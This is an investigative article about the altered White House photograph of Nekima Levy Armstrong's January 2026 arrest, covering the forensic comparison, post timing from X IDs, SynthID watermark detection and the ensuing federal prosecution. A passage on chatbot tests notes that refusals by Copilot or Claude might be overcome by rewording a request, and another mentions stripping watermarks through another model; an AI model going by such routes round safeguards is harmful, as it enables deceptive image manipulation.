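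That same morning Noem's account posted a picture of the arrest on X, formerly Twitter. Mediaite's *Woman In AI-Altered Image Posted By White House* says that, judging from the angle, the picture was probably a frame from an agent's footage. If so, the agent's assurance proved false within hours. He may have known it was false, or he may not have known what his superiors would do with the footage. Levy Armstrong remembered him saying that he "was just asked to record this video", which would suggest the decision was someone else's, but Brook and Raza do not quote that line. She also remembered him smirking. She called him an FBI agent, but Brook and Raza do not name his agency.

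Levy Armstrong's husband made the recording and decided when to start and stop it. Her organisation, the Racial Justice Network, released it on 23 January, after the White House had posted the altered picture. Because the recording comes from her side, it calls for caution about what happened before it begins and after it ends. This matters less for her demeanour, because the video follows her from when the agents approach until she reaches the vehicle, including the walk during which a tearful picture would have to have been taken. It also records the agents' words, so the assurance about Twitter does not depend on anyone's memory. DHS did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment.

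Other witnesses described her the same way, though all of them were on her side. Kushner told the Star Tribune that he was present and that she was "completely calm and composed". "My wife wasn't taken, she gave herself up," Marques Armstrong told Sahan Journal. Levy Armstrong said in a statement quoted in The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Activists released from custody after arrests tied to church service disruption* (2026), "I surrendered myself peacefully, deliberately". They were describing how she behaved once the agents arrived, so their remarks are not evidence that prosecutors had agreed to an appointment at the courthouse.

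### Warrants, phones and a neighbour's door

Agents arrested Allen at the same hotel. At the 29 January press conference, she said she had asked several times to see a warrant. When agents finally showed her one on a phone, she said, it had Levy Armstrong's name on it, and they hurried to find paperwork with Allen's name. She also said she was strip-searched. The Spokesman-Recorder gave some support to her complaint about the paperwork, reporting on the day of the arrests that prosecutors failed to produce warrants at the arrests or at first in court, and then produced a heavily redacted one.

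FBI Director Kash Patel announced the arrest of the third protester, William Kelly, just after noon. Kelly later said that HSI agents had entered his neighbour's home by mistake, with guns drawn, the day after he had given his correct address in court. Together with the tackling of Strong-Allen, his account suggests that the operation moved quickly and that agents made basic errors about people and places. However, most of the witnesses to these errors are defendants in the case, and Kushner, who confirmed that agents seized the wrong woman, is not an independent source either.

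Agents took Levy Armstrong's and Allen's phones. Levy Armstrong said on 29 January that the FBI had repeatedly tried to get into the phones and had not returned either one. Kushner said Homeland Security agents had followed and stopped one of the lawyers who had been at the arrest, and had threatened to arrest her because they believed she had taken a phone.

### The courthouse and the jail

The two women appeared that day before Magistrate Judge Douglas Micko in the federal courthouse in St. Paul. Micko ordered their release. He found that they did not threaten public safety and were unlikely to miss future hearings, Sahan Journal reported. Prosecutors asked him to pause the order while they sought a review, and Gottfried reported that Micko agreed. Levy Armstrong said a one-hour delay turned into another day in custody.

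She blamed the courthouse for part of that delay. She told CNN that more than 150 peaceful supporters had come, and that officials closed the building hours early and would not let her lawyers back in. Sahan Journal counted about 50 people inside and outside. The Spokesman-Recorder confirmed that security officers, citing an order from the Marshals Service, cleared demonstrators and journalists from the lobby, but it did not report that they shut out her lawyers.

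Marshals then drove the women to Sherburne County Jail, which also holds immigration detainees for ICE. Levy Armstrong said they wore three sets of restraints: chains on their ankles, a chain around the waist, and handcuffs with a board between the cuffs that kept the women from moving their wrists. They rode in the back of a van without seat belts. She compared the journey to the transport of enslaved people and said that none of it was necessary. The CNN interview includes no response from the marshals. By 4:30 p.m. their supporters had heard that the women were at the jail, and some feared that the government would move them out of Minnesota. While Levy Armstrong was in custody, her husband told her about the White House picture.

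### The release order

Laura Provinzino, a federal district judge, reviewed the question afresh and ruled on Friday 23 January. Prosecutors made two arguments for keeping the women in jail.

Prosecutors first claimed a right to a detention hearing, at which a judge decides whether any conditions would make release safe. Federal law allows these hearings only in certain kinds of cases. Prosecutors said this one qualified because conspiracy against rights was a crime of violence, or because the case involved a child victim or a dangerous weapon. Provinzino found no factual or legal support for either claim. A crime of violence requires physical force, but a person can conspire to "injure, oppress, threaten, or intimidate" someone without using it. Micko had already asked prosecutors what further evidence they would bring to a hearing, and they had none. He said he would have reached the same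 decision after a hearing.

Prosecutors also argued that the women might flee, relying on the surveillance at the hotel and, in Allen's case, on a history of missed court dates. They called Levy Armstrong's driving reckless and said that the bags and rooms showed "preparations to flee or relocate". The defence answered that people who have received death threats, and whose home addresses are circulating, have good reason to stay in a hotel in their own city. Provinzino called the government's evidence "simply speculative". There was no sign that either woman had a home outside Minnesota, close ties to another country or any plan to leave, and neither had knowingly evaded the police. Although the women knew they were under investigation, they had stayed at a hotel that agents knew about.

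This finding fits Kushner's claim that Levy Armstrong was ready to surrender, but Provinzino did not need to decide whether Kushner had made an offer or whether Rosen had accepted it. If Kushner did make an offer, Keenan was describing Levy Armstrong as a fugitive even though her lawyer had tried to bring her to the courthouse that same morning.

Provinzino kept Micko's conditions. The women had to accept supervision by probation officers, stay in Minnesota unless an officer approved a trip, avoid victims and witnesses, possess no weapons, and come no closer to Cities Church than the nearest public sidewalk. The judge also made them hand over their passports and refused the government's request for a $10,000 bond. They left jail early on Friday afternoon. Levy Armstrong had been arrested on Thursday morning, so she spent about 30 hours in custody, though CNN's interviewer put it at 36. Another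 magistrate judge released Kelly the same day.

Levy Armstrong later asked the court to loosen her release conditions. In her motion, quoted in Raw Story's *White House shamed in court for using deep fake*, she argued that she often travelled for work and activism and should not need permission each time, and that the ban on guns in her home also restricted her husband. The court had placed no such limits on co-defendants released on 30 January. She suggested that the court treated them differently because the judge had by then seen a week of what she called the government's "bad faith", including the use of her arrest picture as a "trophy".

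## The photograph that Noem's account posted

At 9:21 a.m. Minneapolis time on 22 January, Noem's official X account posted a picture of Levy Armstrong under arrest (the "Noem photograph"). Attorney General Bondi had announced the arrest 53 minutes earlier, writing that agents had made it "minutes ago", so the picture probably reached the public within about an hour of the arrest.

### What the picture shows

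Levy Armstrong is looking ahead with her arms behind her back. She is not crying. An officer with a badge hanging from the neck stands behind her, and the officer's face is pixelated. Lights shine through a curtain to the left of her head.

In *Fact Check*, for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Thompson (2026) described Levy Armstrong's face in the photograph as "composed and expressionless". The Associated Press called her expression "neutral" in *FACT FOCUS*, carried by the San Mateo Daily Journal. *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*, a Washington Post report reprinted in the Daily Herald, called it "blank" and added that she was in handcuffs. The hotel video, which shows agents handcuffing her, supports that detail.

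The blur makes it hard to tell who the officer is. Noem's caption credits two agencies with the arrest but does not identify the officer.

### The caption

In the first of her caption's three sentences, Noem wrote that "Homeland Security Investigators and FBI agents" had arrested Levy Armstrong. She got the name of Homeland Security Investigations slightly wrong, but the claim is well supported. Bondi credited the same two agencies in her post, and an affidavit published as *Lemon Complaint* describes an investigation by special agents from both.

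Noem also wrote that Levy Armstrong "played a key role in orchestrating the Church Riots in St. Paul, Minnesota". Bondi had used the word "allegedly" in a similar sentence, but Noem left it out, presenting an accusation as fact before Levy Armstrong had appeared in court. Good evidence supports the "key role". The affidavit, as quoted by the Star Tribune, describes Levy Armstrong and Allen giving the group instructions, leading chants and giving interviews "as apparent leaders of the organization". "Church Riots" is much harder to defend, and the plural is wrong because the caption concerned a single protest.

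The second sentence gave the charge as "a federal crime under 18 USC 241", which is conspiracy against rights. It carries a maximum of ten years in prison, according to *Federal agents arrest suspects in anti-ICE church protest* (Singh, 2026). Noem named the right statute, but FBI Director Kash Patel linked the arrest to the FACE Act, and some news reports gave that law as the charge. The two laws overlap in this case because the complaint, as Gottfried reported, alleged a conspiracy against the free exercise of religion at a place of worship, a right that prosecutors said the FACE Act secures.

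In the last sentence, Noem called religious freedom "the bedrock of the United States" and said "there is no first amendment right to obstruct someone from practicing their religion". Few lawyers would say the Constitution protects physically blocking worshippers, but the protesters deny that they blocked anyone, and the offence Noem had just named does not depend on obstruction. The phrase "physical obstruction" comes from the FACE Act, and Magistrate Judge Micko had crossed out that part of the law on the arrest warrants. According to Gottfried, Micko wrote that there was no probable cause to charge the women under it.

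Noem's caption could lead readers to think that a judge had approved a charge of obstruction, though she may have used "obstruct" loosely to mean "interrupt", and the protest did end the service. Readers could not check the caption against the affidavit until the court unsealed it on Friday.

Noem repeated the last sentence in a 23 January statement, which NTD's *3 Alleged Ringleaders of St. Paul Church Riot Arrested* (2026) quotes. Bondi had also written on Thursday that religious freedom was "the bedrock of this country". The similar wording suggests that the two departments coordinated their messages, although one official may have copied the other.

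### Two Noem accounts

The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) reported that several image search tools had traced the picture's first appearance on the web to "a pair of tweets" by Noem. One came from @Sec_Noem, her official account as secretary, and the other from @KristiNoem.

Latin Times (2026) embedded the post from @Sec_Noem, while the Daily Caller News Foundation and CafeMom (2026) embedded the one from @KristiNoem. The visible text is the same, but the links to the picture differ, which indicates that these were two separate posts, not one post shared by both accounts.

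It is not clear which of Noem's two accounts posted the picture first. Thompson published the web address of the @Sec_Noem post, which includes an identification number that gives the time. The embedded copies of the @KristiNoem post show only the date, but its identification number would settle the order. CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* reported that Noem "first posted" the picture, but this means only that she posted it before the White House did. The order of her two posts makes little difference to the history of the picture. It is also not known whether Noem or a member of her staff wrote the posts.

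*White House alters arrest photo of ICE protester*, an Ars Technica article (Brodkin, 2026), reports that DHS also used the unaltered picture in a press release about the arrest. Gottfried dated a DHS press release on the arrests to Friday 23 January. If this was the same release, it came out a day after the posts, so it was not the first place the picture was published.

A February column in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Trump officials used AI to distort a photo of an anti-ICE activist*, wrongly said that officials had released the manipulated picture on Noem's account as well as the White House's. Thompson's screenshot of the @Sec_Noem post shows the composed face, and The Minnesota Star Tribune's *White House posted altered photo depicting activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying* (2026) also attributes the composed version to that account. The earliest copy of the tearful version that The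 Intercept found was on the White House account. CBS News reported that Vice President Vance reposted the tearful version.

### Timing the posts

The Associated Press timed Bondi's announcement at 9:28 a.m. Eastern time, Noem's post at 10:21 and the White House post at 10:54. Minneapolis is an hour behind Eastern time. Anyone can check the times of the two posts to the second, because X builds the time into each post's identification number.

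According to X's developer documentation, every post has a 64-bit number generated by a system called Snowflake. The number combines the time the post was created, the server that generated the number, and a sequence number for items created within the same millisecond. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022), a study of Twitter data, describes how to separate these parts.

The last 22 binary digits hold the server and sequence numbers. Dividing the ID by 2 to the power of 22, or 4,194,304, and discarding the remainder removes these digits and leaves the number of milliseconds since Snowflake's starting point. The software documentation *snowflakeid_twitter(Representation)* (Moura, 2026) gives that starting point as 1,288,834,974,657 milliseconds after the beginning of 1970, or 4 November 2010. Adding the two figures gives the time of the post.

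| Step | @Sec_Noem | White House |
|---|---|---|
| Post number | 2014357826081071513 | 2014365986388951194 |
| Divided by 4,194,304, remainder discarded | 480,260,330,696 | 480,262,276,265 |
| Starting point added: milliseconds since 1970 | 1,769,095,305,353 | 1,769,097,250,922 |
| Universal time (UTC), 22 January 2026 | 15:21:45 | 15:54:10 |
| Eastern time | 10:21:45 | 10:54:10 |
| Minneapolis time | 9:21:45 | 9:54:10 |

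The difference is 1,945,569 milliseconds, or 32 minutes and 25.6 seconds. Thompson gave the gap as 33 minutes, which is the difference between 10:21 and 10:54 without the seconds.

The results agree to the minute with the times reported by the Associated Press. The 2022 study places the starting point at the first tweet, in 2006, but counting from then would date Noem's post to 2021. The method also works for a third post from the same day, in which the White House official Kaelan Dorr responded to questions about the altered picture. Its number corresponds to 1:51 p.m. Eastern, which is consistent with the Associated Press's report that he posted on Thursday afternoon.

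These numbers show that @Sec_Noem posted the picture in which Levy Armstrong looks composed before the White House account posted the tearful one. They do not show when the photograph was taken or how long the alteration took. Someone at the White House could have received the picture directly from DHS and started altering it before Noem posted it.

### Who took it, and where

Noem's caption doesn't name the photographer. The most likely candidate is the agent who held up a phone during the arrest. Brodkin quoted Marques Armstrong as saying that an "agent took photos and said it won't go on social media", and that he had known this was a lie.

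Mediaite's inference that the picture came from an agent's footage is reasonable, but it does not establish which device took the picture. Marques Armstrong spoke of photos, not footage. The agent could have taken both the photograph and the video with the same phone, or a colleague could have taken the photograph. One could test the connection by checking the hotel video for a moment when the agent's position, Levy Armstrong's pose and the curtain all match the photograph. The file from the agent's phone would be better evidence, especially if it recorded the time and the device.

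The location is also unconfirmed. The only city Noem's caption names is St. Paul, in reference to the church protest. Agents arrested Levy Armstrong four days after the protest, at the Aloft Hotel in Minneapolis, but Latin Times incorrectly reported that the picture showed her being taken into custody "during a demonstration at a church in St. Paul".

The photograph was most likely taken at the hotel. It shows Levy Armstrong with an escort and her hands behind her back, as they were after agents handcuffed her there, and the curtain suggests that she is indoors. But agents could have driven her to another building in the 53 minutes between Bondi's announcement and Noem's post.

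### What "original" means here

News organisations have described the Noem photograph with different degrees of caution. The Associated Press called it "the original photo", Brodkin wrote "what seems to be the original photo", and The Minnesota Star Tribune called it "a previous version" of the White House picture. It is the original in the sense that it is the earliest known public version. The Intercept searched for earlier copies and found none, although search tools can miss deleted posts and cannot find privately shared pictures.

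Somebody had blurred the officer's face in the photograph that Noem's account posted, and may also have cropped the picture or taken it from a video. Thompson compared the two versions using screenshots, which do not preserve the information a camera stores with a photograph, such as the time and the device.

Somebody edited the picture to add the blur, but there is no evidence that they also changed Levy Armstrong's face. DHS had an obvious reason to hide an officer's identity, but little reason to make a woman it was accusing of orchestrating a riot look calmer than she was. The hotel video, which came from her side, also shows her composed.

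According to Thompson, the same blur appears in the White House copy, so whoever made that copy probably worked from a version in which the officer's face was already blurred. CafeMom wrote that the White House "took the photo posted by Noem". That may be true, but DHS could also have sent the White House the blurred file.

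## How the original was told apart from the White House copy

In the White House copy, Levy Armstrong is sobbing, with tears running down her cheeks and her mouth hanging open. The pose, the officer and the curtain match the Noem photograph. Thompson noted her furrowed brows, and an Agence France-Presse story in Digital Journal mentioned wrinkles on her forehead. In *White House Uses AI to Alter Protester’s Face So That She’s Sobbing*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Harrison Dupré noticed that the bright pink lipstick in Noem's picture was gone.

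The copy also has "ARRESTED" written over it in large bold letters, followed by "FAR-LEFT AGITATOR NEKIMA LEVY ARMSTRONG FOR ORCHESTRATING CHURCH RIOTS IN MINNESOTA" and the White House's name. The post didn't mention the edit. According to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*, the picture was highly realistic and had "no watermark or other indicator" of doctoring. It had about 2.5 million views by Thursday afternoon, according to the Washington Post story in the Daily Herald. X later showed a Community Note, a user-written correction, that described the picture as "digitally altered", according to PetaPixel's *The White House Publishes Manipulated Photo of Protester Being Arrested* (2026).

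Several outlets also thought the copy made her skin darker. PetaPixel attributed this to The Guardian. The digital rights group EFF stated it as fact, while The Philadelphia Inquirer's columnist and Media Education Lab's *Fake Photo of Protester in Minneapolis* said more cautiously that her skin appeared darker. These are judgements by eye. A simple check would be to compare the brightness of the same patch of forehead in both files, and of something outside the face, such as the badge. If only the forehead was darker in the copy, the edit darkened her skin. Even then, the change might not have been deliberate, since software that redraws a face can alter its tone by accident.

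It is less clear whether the edit changed her hair. Harrison Dupré wrote that everything else in the picture was the same, and CBS News described only a new expression and tears. A tool that redraws a face may also redraw the hair around it, but neither comparison mentions any change to her hair.

### Laying one picture over the other

Thompson loaded screenshots of both posts into InVID-WeVerify, a browser plug-in for checking pictures and video. The plug-in made an animated overlay in which any differences between the pictures appear to move. Thompson found that the officer's body, the background and the pixelated blur over the officer's face were unchanged. Hany Farid, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founded the image forensics firm GetReal Security, also overlaid the pictures. He told The Washington Post that the White House had posted a manipulated image.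 The Guardian published a slider that let readers compare the pictures themselves.

The Associated Press fact check used small details to rule out one innocent explanation, that an agent took two pictures a few seconds apart and Levy Armstrong began to cry in between. The officer's badge and the lights shining through the curtain are in the same positions in both pictures. A badge hanging from someone's neck swings as the person moves, and background lights shift relative to a person's head when the camera or the person moves. Two separate photographs of people on the move would be very unlikely to match in both respects.

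The identical blur is even stronger evidence, because it suggests that somebody blurred the picture once, before there were two versions of it. Software pixelates a face by dividing an area into square blocks and filling each block with one colour, usually the average of its pixels. The pattern depends on where the area starts, how large the blocks are and how they line up with the face. Two people who separately pixelated the same photograph would need to make all the same choices to produce the same pattern.

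Thompson compared screenshots by eye, so "unchanged" here means no visible difference. A pixel-by-pixel comparison of the files on X would be more exact and might show how far the edit extended beyond the face.

An overlay also cannot show which of the two faces is real, because it would look the same if someone had edited a photograph of Levy Armstrong crying to make her look calm. The hotel video and her lawyer's account of the arrest make that very unlikely.

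### Detection software and attempts to repeat the edit

The New York Times ran each picture through Resemble.AI, an AI detection system, which classified Noem's as real and found signs of manipulation in the White House's. The AI Incident Database's entry on the episode, *Incident 1357* (2026), lists the newspaper's report as *White House Posts Photo Altered to Show Arrested Minnesota Protester Crying*, and EFF quoted the report's main findings.

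Developers typically train detectors on many genuine and artificial pictures, until the software can sort them by traces that people rarely notice, such as irregular texture. Unlike an overlay, a detector needs only one picture, so it can help show which face is the altered one.

"Real" presumably means that the software found no sign of AI generation or of the kinds of manipulation it checks for. It cannot mean untouched, because somebody had already pixelated the officer's face in Noem's picture. The text over the White House copy is also a manipulation, but the AI Incident Database's summary refers specifically to signs of facial manipulation.

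EFF's quotation from the Times gives no score or error rate, so the confidence level of Resemble.AI's result is hard to judge. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes detectors of AI-generated content as generally less reliable than methods that trace where a picture came from. The paper presents Google's own alternative to such detectors, so it is not neutral, but the caution is reasonable. Resemble.AI's result is most useful as support for the evidence from the video and the overlay.

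The Times also asked two chatbots, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, to alter Noem's picture, and reported that both produced images "nearly identical" to the White House's version. The technology site Gizmodo tried something similar with four chatbots, according to *White House Defends AI-Altered Photo of Activist, Raising Misinformation and Accountability Fears*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT would edit the picture to show Levy Armstrong crying, while Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude refused.

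These experiments show that making the copy required no special skill or equipment. They do not identify the tool, because programs from rival companies produced nearly the same picture. The refusals don't rule out Copilot or Claude, since a chatbot may refuse a request and then accept it when it is reworded. Somebody could also have made the edit by hand. The Washington Post reported that it was unclear whether the picture was made with AI or more traditional photo-editing software.

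Some coverage was less careful. Harrison Dupré's headline states that the White House used AI, although neither the White House nor DHS had yet answered Futurism's question about that. PetaPixel assumed that an AI tool was responsible because officials had not explained how they altered the picture. It also cited Poynter, a journalism institute, which had counted at least 14 White House posts that used AI by October 2025. That record and the ease of the edit make AI the most likely method, but they are little help in identifying the program the editor used. Google's watermark offered a more direct way to identify it.

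### How SynthID works

SynthID is an invisible watermark that Google adds to pictures people make or edit with its AI tools. Gowal and colleagues describe a system in which an encoder slightly changes a picture's pixels after an AI tool has produced it. A decoder later examines a picture and scores how strongly it appears to contain the watermark.

Engineers train the encoder and decoder together. The encoder f turns a picture x into a watermarked picture f(x). The decoder g should return +1 for f(x) and −1 for x. Training reduces the decoder's mistakes while keeping d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε, where d measures how different the two pictures look and ε is the largest difference the engineers will accept. Without that limit, the encoder could make detection easy by stamping a visible logo on every picture. During training, the engineers also crop, compress and otherwise alter the pictures so that the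 decoder learns to find the watermark after ordinary use.

The system then turns the decoder's score into an answer. Gowal and colleagues describe one method, which compares the score with those of pictures known to have no watermark. Suppose 999 of these pictures all score lower than the one being tested. The method adds one to the number that score at least as high, which is zero, and one to the total, giving 1/1,000, or 0.1%. If the engineers accept a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the system can report a watermark. It can also compare the score with those of watermarked pictures, and decline to answer when the evidence is unclear.

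Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version available to Google's partners, on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of alteration. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it detected 99.98% of the watermarks. It detected about 98% after the most severe combinations of changes, and all of them when the only change was an overlay such as text or a logo. Based on these figures, neither the White House's caption nor X's compression should have hidden a watermark.

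However, those tests used a different version from the one in Google's products, and the watermark covered the whole picture. If somebody used Google's AI to make a tearful face and pasted only the face into the original photograph, most of the final picture would have no watermark. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says that some edits are too small to carry a detectable watermark. Someone could also deliberately weaken or remove the watermark by putting the picture through another AI model, although there is no evidence that anyone did so here.

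### Three answers about the same file

The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes how its journalists tried to identify the tool on 22 January. They followed Google's instructions to upload a picture to Gemini and ask about it. In the first check, they uploaded the White House copy, a cropped and re-encoded version of it, and the Noem photograph. They included the cropped version to test Google's claim that SynthID survives such changes. They repeated the check twice after publishing a story based on the first answer.

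| Check on 22 January | Gemini's answer about the White House copy | Did the answer mention SynthID? |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication | Google AI had probably generated or modified all or part of it | Yes |
| A few hours after publication | It was "an authentic photograph" | No |
| Less than an hour later | It was not made with Google AI, but another company's AI was possible | Yes |

The first answer was the same for the cropped version. The Intercept reported that the White House had altered the picture with Google's AI, but a Google spokesperson said the company could not reproduce the result and asked the journalists to try again. That request led to the two later checks.

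When Google introduced Gemini's image verification feature, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) said that Gemini would check for the watermark and "use its own reasoning" to write a response. Users therefore see the chatbot's text, which may mix the watermark detector's result with Gemini's interpretation of the picture.

Gemini's first answer included claims that a watermark could not support. According to the answer, "technical markers" showed the use of Google's tools "to alter the subject's appearance", and Noem's version appeared to be the original photograph. A SynthID watermark can show that Google's AI made or edited at least part of a picture, but not that the edit changed a woman's expression, or which of two pictures came first. Gemini could have inferred both by comparing the files, which the journalists had uploaded together.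 The detector may still have found a watermark, but at least part of the answer came from the chatbot rather than the detector.

The second answer is weak evidence about the watermark. The journalists had specifically asked Gemini for a SynthID check, but its answer did not mention one. The answer also described Levy Armstrong as "looking stoic", which fits the Noem photograph, not the tearful picture they were asking about.

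Gemini made similar mistakes with other pictures. Two weeks earlier, Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* (2026) reported that Gemini called an AI-generated picture of an unmasked agent "likely a real photograph". Another company's tool had made that picture, so SynthID could not have helped. The British fact-checker Full Fact found that two Gemini models described an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested seven chatbots by giving them ten news photographs to verify, and Columbia Journalism Review's account of the tests warned that such tools often get this wrong.

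Only the third answer reads like a plain report of a detector's result. Even if it was accurate, it does not rule out the use of Google's AI. According to the help page, small edits may carry no detectable watermark, and repeated alterations can make a watermark undetectable, though the same page also says that a missing watermark means Google AI did not create or edit the picture.

The first and third answers contradict each other about the same file. The Intercept could not determine whether the first was a false alarm or the third had missed a watermark. A decoder should give the same score each time it receives the same file, and Google probably did not change the decoder that afternoon. More likely, Gemini used the detector differently, perhaps by checking a different file or by not running a check at all before the first answer. The journalists had uploaded three files for that check.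 A version of Google's help page from later in 2026 limits users to one file at a time.

The Intercept had not saved the exact wording of its first question, but it gave Google the files and enough information to look for the exchange in the company's logs. Katelin Jabbari, a Google communications manager, said, "We're trying to understand the discrepancy," and added that nobody at the company had been able to reproduce the first result. After further questions she replied, "Sorry, don't have anything for you." Google had still given no explanation when The Intercept revised its original story and headline on 24 January.

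Google's failure to reproduce the first answer is some evidence against that answer, although the company had an interest in showing that its tool had not made the picture. SynthID had also been useful in other cases, and The Intercept noted that the tool had recently identified a supposed arrest photograph of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, as AI-generated.

Checking the file again has since become easier. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, a product page, announces that the SynthID Detector is opening to everyone after trials with journalists and other media professionals. The detector is a separate website, so a check there would not depend on a conversation with Gemini. It also covers watermarked content from partners, including OpenAI. Finding a watermark in the file the White House posted would be strong evidence that somebody had used a tool from Google or one of its partners.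 A negative result would leave many possibilities open, including Grok and ordinary photo-editing software.

### The official confirmation

A senior White House official confirmed to NBC News on the day of the post that someone had altered the picture, according to Tech Newsday's *White House confirms altered image of Minnesota protester shared as meme* (2026). The official called the picture a "meme" and referred to a post in which Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director, wrote that "the memes will continue".

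Khaleej Times' *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026), a version of the Agence France-Presse story, instead called Dorr's post an indirect acknowledgement of the alteration. A White House spokesperson told NOTUS by email that the account "often posts memes to effectively communicate our message". The spokesperson also said that pictures of immigration detainees that President Trump had shown reporters that Monday "were not digitally altered", but NOTUS quoted no such assurance about the picture of Levy Armstrong.

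An unnamed official gave NBC News the confirmation, and Tech Newsday reported it second-hand. But the White House had little to gain by falsely admitting to posting an altered picture, and the admission agrees with the overlay and the hotel video. Together, the three establish that somebody made the White House copy from the same picture Noem posted, and that the tears are fake.

The evidence does not establish who altered the photograph. Tech Newsday's opening sentence says the White House acknowledged altering it, but the article reports the official confirming only that somebody had modified it. The Intercept's searches found no copy of the tearful version earlier than the White House post, so a member of the White House staff is the most likely editor. Someone at DHS or outside the government could also have made the altered version and sent it to the White House privately. The Washington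 Post reported that Dorr had coordinated the White House's digital strategy, but neither that role nor the defence of the picture shows that Dorr made or ordered it. The editor's working file, or the messages sent with it, could show who altered the photograph and with what program.

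## The court record from the warrants to the motions to dismiss

Levy Armstrong and 37 other people face federal charges over the church protest for conspiracy against rights and for violating the part of the FACE Act that covers places of worship. All 38 have pleaded not guilty, according to MPR News. District Judge Laura Provinzino, who ordered Levy Armstrong's release in January, presides over the case. Magistrate Judge Douglas Micko, who handled the arrest warrants, has ruled on some pretrial disputes.

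### Three warrants out of eight

Prosecutors started with a criminal complaint dated 20 January, which sets out the charges and the sworn evidence for them. That day, Micko considered requests for eight arrest warrants. He found probable cause for the warrants against Levy Armstrong, Allen and Kelly, and refused the other five. For Levy Armstrong, he approved only the conspiracy charge and refused the FACE Act charge.

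She first faced a separate FACE Act charge when a grand jury indicted her on 29 January, six days after she left jail. Early reports that agents arrested her on a FACE Act charge were therefore wrong.

Micko could approve the conspiracy charge and refuse the FACE Act charge without contradicting himself. Conspiracy is a crime of agreement, so prosecutors can prove it without showing that anyone carried out the plan, whereas the FACE Act punishes the force, threat or obstruction itself. But his decision pointed to a difficulty for prosecutors, because Gerber's account of the car park meeting included no plan for force, threats or obstruction.

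Prosecutors also wanted the other five warrants, but on 23 January a panel of the federal appeals court declined to order anyone to sign them. The decision did not establish that the evidence against the five was too weak, because appeals courts rarely give such orders and can refuse when prosecutors have another option. Prosecutors could still go to a grand jury, and they did so within a week.

### From three defendants to 39

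A grand jury can approve charges that a judge has turned down. On 29 January, a grand jury indicted nine people on both counts: Levy Armstrong, Allen, Kelly, Don Lemon, Georgia Fort, Jerome Richardson, Jamael Lundy, Trahern Crews and Ian Austin. Prosecutors had earlier tried and failed to charge Fort by complaint. Lawfare, a legal analysis site, describes her as an independent reporter who, like Lemon, says she was at the church to cover the protest.

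The indictment carries the names of six Justice Department lawyers. Five worked at its headquarters, including Attorney General Bondi and Harmeet Dhillon, who ran the Civil Rights Division. The sixth was Dan Rosen, the US attorney for Minnesota. News From The States, a network of state news sites, reported that the department's top officials had sought the charges against the journalists, and that a career prosecutor assigned to the case quit in disgust.

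Prosecutors presented the case to a grand jury a second time on 26 February and obtained a superseding indictment that added 30 defendants. WDEF's *DOJ says 30 more defendants charged for roles in anti-ICE protest* reported that agents had arrested 25 of them by the time the Justice Department announced the indictment the next day. The charges stayed the same, but prosecutors expanded their list of "overt acts", the steps they say the group took to carry out its plan, from 29 to 41.

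That made 39 defendants. On 20 March, prosecutors asked the court to dismiss the charges against one of them, Heather Danae Lewis, and it did so three days later. Micko mentioned the dismissal in a footnote to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 10 June but did not give the government's reason. Lemon, Fort and two other defendants called Lewis "an innocent person" and argued that the mistake of charging her made it more urgent for prosecutors to hand over evidence. The dismissal has little bearing on Levy Armstrong, who appears throughout the recordings, but it supports the complaint that prosecutors did not look closely enough at each defendant.

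Bondi and Dhillon have since left their posts. Todd Blanche was acting attorney general by early May 2026, according to a photo caption in Burris's article, and is the most recent department head named in coverage of the case.

### What prosecutors have to prove

The First Amendment restrains only the government, so a protester who shouts over a sermon does not violate the congregation's constitutional rights. Prosecutors therefore need a law that protects worshippers from private individuals, and in both counts they rely on the FACE Act.

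Section 241, the conspiracy law, makes it a crime to "conspire to injure, oppress, threaten, or intimidate any person" exercising a right under the Constitution or federal law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Indictment Over Disruption of Minneapolis Church Service Unsealed* (2026) quotes this passage and the corresponding one from the FACE Act. The *Joint Motion to Dismiss Counts One and Two*, which 33 defendants filed on 24 June, breaks both offences into elements.

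| Charge | What prosecutors must prove | Facts they allege |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | People made an agreement | Text messages, a flyer, scouting near the church and a briefing in the car park |
| Conspiracy | Its purpose was to oppress, threaten or intimidate people exercising a federal right | A secret plan to surprise the congregation and "disrupt business as usual" |
| Conspiracy | Each defendant joined willingly and shared that purpose | More than 30 attended the briefing, and all entered the church |
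| FACE Act | The defendant used force, a threat of force or physical obstruction | Protesters filled most of the main aisle, made hostile gestures and blocked the stairs to the childcare area |
| FACE Act | The defendant meant to injure, intimidate or interfere with someone | Protesters surrounded the pastor and shouted at congregants |
| FACE Act | That person was lawfully exercising religious freedom at a place of worship | The pastor was leading a Sunday service |
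| FACE Act, as charged here | Someone suffered bodily injury as a result | One congregant suffered an injury, which prosecutors do not specify |

The FACE Act defines several of these words more narrowly than ordinary speech does. To "intimidate" is to put someone in reasonable fear of bodily harm, and to "interfere with" is to restrict someone's freedom of movement. "Physical obstruction" means making it impossible to enter or leave the building, or making passage to or from it "unreasonably difficult or hazardous". Interrupting a sermon does not by itself meet any of these definitions.

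A first FACE Act offence normally carries up to a year in prison, but the maximum rises to ten years if bodily injury results. The conspiracy charge carries up to another ten. The defence lawyers described both counts as felonies with a combined maximum of 20 years, while News From The States called the FACE Act count a misdemeanour. Prosecutors are presumably referring to the injury of the woman who slipped and broke her arm as she ran out. If so, they would need to show that illegal conduct by the protesters caused her fall.

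### A planned disruption that ended a service

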